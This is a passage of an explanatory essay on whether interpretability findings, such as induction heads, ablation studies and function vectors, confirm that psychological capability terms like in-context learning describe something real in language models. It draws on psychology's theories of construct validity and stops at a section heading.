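# Whether finding a model's internal mechanisms shows that its capabilities are real

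## Capability constructs and the evidence found inside models

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. After training on very large collections of writing, they can translate, answer examination questions and write software. Researchers often describe these abilities in psychological terms, such as reasoning, memory, or theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). They usually support such a description with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Other researchers try to identify the parts inside a model that produce a given behavior, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and they have succeeded for some simple behaviors.

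Researchers disagree about what finding the mechanisms behind a model's behavior implies for the psychological terms used to describe it. The finding might confirm that the model has the capability people credited it with. It might also show that one term covers several different things, or that the term never fit.

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, which may differ from what it did on a given test. A model that fails a badly worded arithmetic question may still be able to add. Researchers therefore have to infer a capability rather than read it directly from a score.

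### Constructs

Psychologists have made inferences of this kind about people for a century, and they call the inferred attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. The paper illustrates this with anxiety-proneness, using invented figures. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety-proneness is then the better interpretation, although no one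 has observed it directly.

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished two kinds of construct. An "intervening variable" only summarizes data. Their example is electrical resistance, since stating a wire's resistance amounts to stating how many amperes a given voltage will produce. A "hypothetical construct", such as the electron, is something claimed to exist, and that claim means more than the observations that support it.

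Their main psychological case was "habit strength", a quantity in Clark Hull's theory of how animals learn. Hull wrote it as

H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

where w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the time between signal and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. M sets the ceiling, and the remaining letters are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. To ask whether habit strength exists, on this reading, is only to ask whether the equation fits. A theorist could give the last bracket a name of its own, say "cumulative reinforcement", and would have added no fact by doing so; MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent ways to carve up the formula. The position changes once Hull says that habit strength is also a state of the nervous system. The equation could then fit perfectly and the theory still be false. They called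 this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

B. F. Skinner used only intervening variables, so, as MacCorquodale and Meehl observed, no finding about inner events could count against his theory. But hypothetical constructs refer to entities that must be compatible with what is known one level down, in this case neurology. Theorists also shift from one use to the other without saying so. Freud's followers could introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs and a few pages later describe it as flowing, meeting a dam and turning back into earlier channels, although the nervous system has no pipes to carry it.

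Terms for language models' capabilities can likewise shift from describing performance to explaining it. "Reasoning" may begin as a label for a model's average score on a set of puzzles. Someone then explains that the model solved an unfamiliar puzzle *because* it can reason. Discoveries about the model's internals could confirm or refute that explanation, but not the label, which only summarizes scores.

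### Three accounts of a valid test

The problem of construct validity in psychology is to say when a test measures the construct its designers had in mind. Three answers have had the most influence.

Cronbach and Meehl answered with the nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test measures it well when the scores relate to other measurements as the network predicts. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. A researcher who concludes that the theory is wrong may revise it by splitting the construct, for instance by dividing anxiety into several types.

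Samuel Messick applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself. In his *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, validity covers both the meaning of the scores and the social values that enter into their use. Michael Kane later refined this approach, requiring testers to defend each step from a score to an interpretation or decision.

The third account is the strictest about requiring the attribute to exist. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The paper concludes that researchers validating a test should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes.

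### Freiesleben's argument

That recommendation seems to suit interpretability researchers, and the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben considered whether they could follow it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he asked which of the three accounts should govern claims about language models' capabilities.

He finds the causal account too demanding. It is at least plausible that human reasoning corresponds to something biological, but it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Inferring that the attribute exists requires strong evidence, which defenders of the causal account must supply.

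The first reply Freiesleben allows realists about capabilities comes from interpretability. If researchers could show that a specific circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a particular computation) causes a regularity in the model's behavior, then the capability would correspond to a real causal structure, as Borsboom requires. Freiesleben accepts the form of this reply but doubts the evidence for it. He writes that the mechanisms found so far mostly concern narrow behaviors, involving facts about places such as Paris, objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and operations such as addition. These mechanisms give partial support to realism about capabilities. A convincing case would require robust mappings between internal structures and the patterns of behavior that go with a complex capability like reasoning.

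Freiesleben also rejects two other responses open to the causal theorist. The first is to conclude that benchmarks measure no capability at all and reserve capability words for humans. He thinks this is too restrictive, because people use these words to describe and predict what models do, and the words can be useful for that without any metaphysics. The second is to identify the capability with the behavior itself. But a model's behavior on theory-of-mind tasks does not cause its behavior on reasoning tasks, however well the two correlate, and without causation this position differs little from Cronbach and Meehl's.

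Freiesleben favors the nomological account because, in his view, the inferential approach of Messick and Kane gives too little help in saying what the construct is. He recommends starting with a nomological network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of cognitive abilities. It treats reasoning as a composite of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and relates it to neighboring abilities such as working memory. Benchmark scores should then show the relations the theory predicts. A model that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would conflict with the theory, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Borsboom and colleagues had objected that psychology's networks are too sparse to fix the meaning of any one term. Freiesleben replies that they are sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas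 it is easy to run more benchmarks on the same model.

The findings may be narrow because the field is young, in which case more work could supply the missing mappings. They may also be narrow because a broad capability has no single mechanism, in which case no number of findings about Paris or addition will add up to one. Freiesleben's argument does not settle this, and much of the disagreement over vindication depends on which explanation is right. His list also omits induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern whatever its subject, which are a less narrow finding than a fact about one city.

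Borsboom's condition is also harder to meet than the interpretability reply implies, because it concerns variation. If one model beats another on a reasoning benchmark, a circuit in the stronger model explains the difference only if the other lacks that circuit or has a weaker version of it. Most circuit studies intervene on a single model. They can show why the intervention would lower that model's score, but not what the benchmark measures across models.

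The nomological account can still include internal evidence. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl allowed links between psychological constructs and those of other sciences, such as neuroanatomy, though they considered such links a minor class. They also recommended observing how people arrive at their answers. One such study showed that a navy aptitude test drew on two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. A finding about a model's internals could likewise add one more link to the nomological network.

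### What researchers look at inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adjusts the numbers. The values the network computes while processing a text are called its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers that govern the computation, stay fixed once training ends.

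Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In "Maria lost her keys because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Maria" and copy information about that name to "she". Between the attention steps, units called neurons process each position separately.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn against treating neurons, attention heads and layers as the natural units of explanation. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and whole layers are too coarse a unit. A claim that a head is "the head for X" therefore needs more support than one clear example of it doing X.

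Three methods supply most of the evidence.

**Ablation** removes or neutralizes a component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. The researcher then checks which behaviors get worse. If only translation gets worse, the component contributes to translation on the inputs tested. Ablation does not reveal what the component computes. It can also mislead, because an unnatural replacement value may disrupt later layers that had nothing to do with the behavior, or another component may compensate for the loss and hide a real contribution.

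**Activation patching** copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information responsible for the difference between the two answers. This evidence is more specific than a drop in score, but it depends on the pair of sentences the researcher chose, and the relevant site may differ for another pair.

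**Probing** means training a small classifier, the probe, to read a variable from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount how early probing studies were criticized for lacking proper baselines; in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. They also note that newer probes still lack causal grounding, which researchers usually address by intervening on what the probe has found.

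Of the three methods, only ablation and patching directly address Borsboom's demand for a cause. A study labeled "mechanistic" may not meet that demand. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that some researchers use the word only for claims about causal mechanisms, while others apply it to any inspection of a model's internals. A few require a complete causal pathway from input to output, and by that standard even induction heads are only one component of an explanation.

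The direction of the search also affects what researchers find. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish researchers who look for components that match a human concept from researchers who take the network apart and ask what each piece does. The first group is likely to find something that correlates with the concept, while the second is more likely to find something unexpected. Researchers who took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. The model could certainly do the sums, but the construct has to settle whether its method counts as "addition" in the sense that a schoolchild adds.

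### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. A short one might read:

sea → mer, dog → chien, house →

A capable model continues with "maison". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, but the two examples are enough. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, where the "shots" are the examples.

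The term "in-context learning" refers to two different measures. The first is the accuracy that a model gains from examples, which is its score with the two word pairs in the prompt minus its score with only "house →". The second is the fall in prediction error as a text goes on. Error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one in four gives an error of about 1.39 and one in two gives about 0.69. Averaged over many documents, the error is lower at late tokens than at early ones because the model has more text to go on.

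The second usage covers much that the first leaves out. A model that has read ten pages of a novel predicts the characters' names better, even though nobody has shown it examples of a task. A researcher who finds the internal cause of this drop in prediction error may have found all or part of the cause of few-shot translation, or something else, and the shared name is not evidence for any of these.

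### A working test

Suppose that researchers announce a mechanism for in-context learning. Whether it vindicates the construct depends on three things.

Testing whether a behavior has an internal cause requires intervening on the model, because a probe can read the task from the activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Someone who uses "in-context learning" only to summarize scores doesn't need to establish such a cause.

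Evidence from inside a model can help show whether the cases a construct groups together have the same cause. In-context learning, for example, is supposed to cover translation pairs, invented labels, changes of format and much else. If one mechanism handles them all, the construct refers to one real thing, but if translation depends on one set of components and invented labels on another, it groups two things under one name. How similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same is debatable, especially between models of different sizes.

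A mechanism offered as evidence for a capability should match the scope of the construct. Suppose removing an attention head ruins few-shot translation but also leaves the model unable to finish an ordinary sentence. The head then supports language processing in general, and the researchers have not yet isolated a cause of in-context learning. Mechanisms can share parts, just as speech and breathing both use the lungs. The problem arises when the mechanism as a whole extends well beyond the construct or covers only a small part of it.

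A construct that passes on all three counts is *vindicated*, and researchers can keep it unchanged. If a cause exists but varies between cases, or covers a different range of cases than the construct does, the natural response is to *revise* the construct by redrawing its boundary or splitting it. Cronbach and Meehl caution that anyone who splits a construct to accommodate awkward results should test the new version on fresh data, because the new boundary may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample.

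To *eliminate* a construct is to drop it. A failed search is not enough to justify this, because ablation can miss a cause when a backup component compensates for its removal. A better reason is that the construct requires something that cannot be there. Libido, with its hydraulic properties, came close to meeting this standard, but MacCorquodale and Meehl called their rejection of it tentative, because neurophysiology was incomplete and might yet find a process with the right formal properties.

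## Ablation and training studies of induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied candidate mechanism for in-context learning. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described them in 2021 in very small transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might produce most of the in-context learning in models of any size. Other researchers have since tested the proposal by removing the heads from trained models and by interfering with how the heads form during training.

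### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text contains token A followed immediately by token B, and A later appears again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict that B comes next.

The head in the earlier layer is a *previous-token head*. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity forward. B's list of numbers then includes the information that the preceding token was A.

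The head in the later layer is the *induction head*. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the current position, with a key, computed from each earlier position. At the second A, the induction head's query encodes "A". The key at each earlier position encodes the token before it, which the previous-token head wrote there. The query best matches the key at B, so the head attends to B and copies its identity to the current position. This raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

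One head can't do this alone because it compares the current position with one earlier position at a time, and without the previous-token head, nothing at B's position records that A came before it. Ordinary single-layer transformers therefore never form induction heads.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so a model can apply it to a surname that never occurred in its training data. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. The same behavior can thus come from two mechanisms even at this small scale.

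### Scores for finding induction heads

Olsson and colleagues could trace these steps in the weights of small models without neurons, but not in large ones. They therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's logit (*copying*).

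The prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that a head puts in the right place. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple version for two copies of a sequence of N tokens:

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the formula includes the weight from position 6 to position 2, where the first B is. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

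Olsson and colleagues calculate a head's copying score by converting its output into its effect on every token's logit, subtracting the average effect and discarding the negative values. They then find the fraction of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token, and rescale that fraction to run from −1 to 1.

This makes "induction head" a label for a pattern of attention and output, close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable. In small models without neurons, Olsson and colleagues confirmed that both scores correlate with measures taken directly from the weights. They could not confirm this in large models, where a high score doesn't guarantee that the two-head circuit is present.

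### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in prediction error, or *loss*, as a text goes on. Their in-context learning score is

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra text. A score of −0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

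"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss at the 50th token of the context and its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was under 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump there. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

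The models' predictions changed as the circuit would lead one to expect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

This evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues note that something else might have developed in the same window and caused both changes, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising for those models.

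"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction heads cause the abrupt transition in in-context learning during training. It changes the architecture so that a head's key can combine information from a position and the one before it, which lets an induction head form without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models do not, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This supports the claim that induction heads cause the transition in small models. In larger models, induction heads could be necessary for the transition without accounting for all of it.

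Olsson and colleagues also found that, after the transition, the in-context learning score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, which they could not fully explain. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained nearly all of this advantage early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. People usually think large models are much better at in-context learning than tiny ones, so the score doesn't seem to measure everything they mean by the term.

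### Ablation in small models and inference in large ones

The strongest evidence in the 2022 study comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded attention held in place. This measures what the head contributes through the content it passes on. It leaves out any effect the head has on where later heads attend, which is how a previous-token head contributes to induction.

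The in-context learning score measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In small models without neurons, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement, while removing most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for context to contribute and widens the gap between early and late tokens. The score can therefore change even when the model's ability to use context doesn't.

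"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations of small models with neurons as strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but as weaker evidence that they account for most of it. Neurons can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing heads one at a time do not simply add up.

They did not ablate their large models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. Their evidence for those models is the timing of the change in training, analogy with small models, and examples of heads that do more than copy. When a sentence was given in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the next word. Another handled made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month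 or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both heads also scored highly on prefix matching with random tokens, at 0.85 and 0.94.

Based on such cases, Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads follow a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which the earlier A only has to resemble the current one. That would connect literal copying to few-shot translation. But examples from a few selected heads can only show that the connection is plausible, and the paper rates its evidence that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

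Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of the basic mechanism in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models without neurons, he replaced the heads' attention with idealized versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The textbook description therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a very small model.

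### Few-shot tasks in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in larger models and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the difference in loss. The models were Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

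Some of the tasks were artificial, so that the models had to rely on the examples. In the repetition task, the prompt labels letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and patternless ones as "Bar". In a word-pair task, the label depends on whether the pair is a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. With ten examples in the prompt, the models gave these percentages of correct answers, where guessing gives about 50:

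| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

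Removing about ten heads from Llama eliminated most of what it had gained on the repetition task, while removing ten random heads had little effect. But InternLM still answered 89% of the word pairs correctly after losing its top 3% of heads, about 69 in all. Either lower-ranked heads or some other mechanism was doing similar work.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy. When Llama had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. In every language task except hate speech detection in Llama, removing induction heads hurt accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them. This is evidence that the heads do something more specific than support language processing in general.

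They then tried *attention knockout*, which leaves the heads in place but blocks each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. If these heads are useful because of prefix matching, this should lower accuracy about as much as removing them. In Llama it nearly did, with accuracy on the repetition task falling to 65.3% for the top 1% of heads. In InternLM, knockout of the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, which was worse than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The drop could also occur because a blocked head still has to distribute its attention somewhere, and so passes on misleading information where an ablated head would pass on a neutral average. The experiment supports the claim that prefix matching matters, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

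### What an induction head needs in order to form

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training to study why induction heads appear so suddenly, which ablating a finished model doesn't explain. They trained two-layer transformers without neurons on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters, then a character of one of the same two kinds, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help.

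Accuracy stalled at 50% while the models guessed between the two labels in front of them. It then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why, Singh and colleagues used a method they call *clamping*, in which they fixed part of the computation at its correct form from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. They identified three parts that have to come together:

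- a previous-token head that copies each token's identity forward
- the match between the current token and that copied information
- the copying of the matched label to the output

With any two of the parts clamped, the model learned the remaining one smoothly.

They illustrate the sudden jump with a toy model that has to learn three sets of numbers a, b and c, where only their product affects the loss:

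L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The starred letters are the correct values. While b and c are close to zero, improving a barely changes the product, so learning starts slowly. As each set grows, the other two improve faster, and the loss falls abruptly. On this account, the jump needs no separate trigger, because each part of the circuit is of little use until the others exist.

The account also explains delays in the jump. More kinds of character made only the match harder to learn, more labels made only copying harder, and both changes delayed the jump. These results come from tiny models trained on artificial data, so they show how such a jump can arise but do not prove that large language models develop the same way.

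### Redundancy and self-repair

The same experiments showed that ablating heads one at a time can make useful heads look unimportant. The second layer had eight heads, and several became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head did almost nothing. But when Singh and colleagues removed every head in that layer except one, the strongest head achieved 98% accuracy alone, and some of the others also did well. Together, the weaker heads could make up for the loss of the strongest.

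In a redundant network like this one, the spare heads were already contributing before the ablation. In self-repair, later components also change what they do when an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate, even though the models were trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so encourages a network to build in backups.

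Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with how far that logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head directly adds 2.0 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this kind of comparison to each head of Pythia-1B, a small open model, over a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed incomplete self-repair.

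A small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because other components may compensate for its loss. Removing many heads at once, as Crosbie and Shutova did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Differences among induction heads

Prefix matching does not specify how a head divides its attention when the current token has appeared many times before. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in a single layer. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another attended mostly to the first, and a third spread its attention evenly. The prefix-matching score would largely miss these differences because it pools a head's attention over all the earlier repetitions.

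When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Saanum and Schulz also mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the word that followed a given word depended on the version. One head at first attended to all versions equally, but after the first three repetitions it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version.

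Such a head uses more context than the A B … A rule requires. Saanum and Schulz examined only attention and did no ablations, so their results don't establish how the differences affect the model's output. The results do suggest that "induction head" covers several strategies, and that a finding about one such head may not apply to another.

### The scope of the causal claim

A model can also learn to solve a task from its context and later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict either from the context or from knowledge stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as they came to rely on stored knowledge, while the training loss kept falling. A correct answer on such data doesn't show which strategy a model used,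 and a mechanism that explains its success early in training may not explain it later.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, count induction heads among the successes of studying models during training. They argue that confirming an association throughout training and across settings justifies confidence in it. That seems right for the link between induction heads and in-context learning, since interventions on architecture, training and finished models all point to a causal contribution. But the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning has strong causal support only in small attention-only models.

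Borsboom's account of validity requires a cause to explain differences between models, and the evidence that induction heads do so is weaker still. Across the eight small models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with a higher top induction score tended to gain more from context, but with so few models the correlation of 0.57 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). In the smallest of those models, removing the neurons in the top induction head's layer impaired copying more than removing the head itself.

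The two measures of in-context learning may also have partly different causes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports, in agreement with earlier work by Yin and Steinhardt, that induction heads matter more for the difference in loss, while few-shot accuracy depends more on function vector heads, which carry information about the task. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that targeted ablation cannot, even in principle, show that the removed heads are the only ones responsible. Their results and the others show that induction heads are a cause of some in-context behavior, but they leave open how much of the rest induction heads cause.

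## Evidence that in-context learning has several mechanisms

A few-shot prompt gives a model several kinds of information. Ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", show what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed, how the text is laid out, and which answer goes with which review. People who say that a model *learns* a task from its examples usually mean that it uses this pairing of reviews and answers. Researchers can test whether it does, without looking inside the model, by putting wrong labels in the examples.

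### Prompts with the wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with labels chosen at random from the same set. They tested six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. They ran each model with both a direct method, in which the model scores each label given the input, and a channel method, in which it scores the input given each label.

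Random labels in the examples lowered the models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly don't learn the mapping from inputs to labels from the prompt, but already have it from training, and that the examples help them find it.

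One weakness of this result is that three of the models, run with the direct method, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy. Min and colleagues noticed this and gave those models less weight.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that Min's experiment had run together. *Task recognition* is working out from the examples which familiar task the prompt contains. A model that relies on it alone would give the same answers if someone shuffled the pairs, so that

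p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

where x is the new input, y its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ the inputs and labels of the examples. *Task learning* is picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

Pan and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had natural wording and correct labels. The second had natural wording and random labels, so only task recognition could help the model. The third had no wording that hinted at the task, and its labels were meaningless symbols, such as numbers or letters, that each stood for the same class throughout a prompt. The model could succeed on the third kind only by learning the mapping from inputs to labels. Since a model may associate "0" with bad reviews, they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every test item.

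With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same across model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did badly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved with more examples. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with natural labels. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min's experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters, for which correct and random labels still give similar accuracy.

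The two abilities therefore respond differently to scale, which is some evidence that they have different causes. But Pan and colleagues allow that large models may handle meaningless labels by matching the pattern to something they saw in training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall. None of these experiments identifies the components responsible for the two abilities.

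### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Two groups reported in 2023 that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task in its prompt, and that inserting this representation into another run makes the model perform that task. Todd, Li and colleagues call it a *function vector* in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

1. Collect prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and keep those that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, record its output at the last token and average it over the prompts. The word "dark" appears in only one of them, so the average mostly reflects what the prompts share.
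2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot → down, up → cold, dark →". The examples now follow no rule, and the model gives "light" a lower probability.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. If the probability of "light" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, say, that head has an effect of 0.15 on this prompt. Do the same for every head, and average the effects over many prompts and tasks.
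4. Take the heads with the largest average effects, which Todd and colleagues set at 10 of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J. The sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the function vector for antonyms.
5. Give the model a new word with no examples, such as "big →", and add the function vector to the activations at the last token about a third of the way through the layers. If the method works, the model answers "small".

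With no examples and no vector, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation. Adding the task's vector raised this to 57.5%, and in Llama 2 70B it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot performance the vector recovers.

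The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with the antonym of x 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it, although a synonym would be the correct completion.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler procedure in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave the model the examples followed by an unrelated word and an arrow, so that the representation of the task couldn't depend on the question. They copied the final arrow's activation from a middle layer and called it the *task vector*. They then ran the model on the real question alone, such as "big →", and replaced the arrow's activation with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept 80 to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy.

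When the prompt's examples demonstrated picking the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from prompts that demonstrated picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. So the vector affects the model's output, which a probe could not have shown.

Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers computations in the layers after it and doesn't contain the answer itself. Todd and colleagues also converted the antonym vector into a distribution over words, with top entries like "lesser", "negate" and "destroy". They built a new vector to match the top 100 words, and it gave 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the original.

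The models already knew antonyms, capital cities and French. A vector that calls up such a skill explains task recognition well, but it does not obviously explain how a large model learns that "7" means a favorable review in one prompt and an unfavorable one in the next. Hendel and colleagues say that their approach may not extend to more complex tasks, and that they have not explained how the model builds or uses the vector.

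### Induction heads compared with function vector heads

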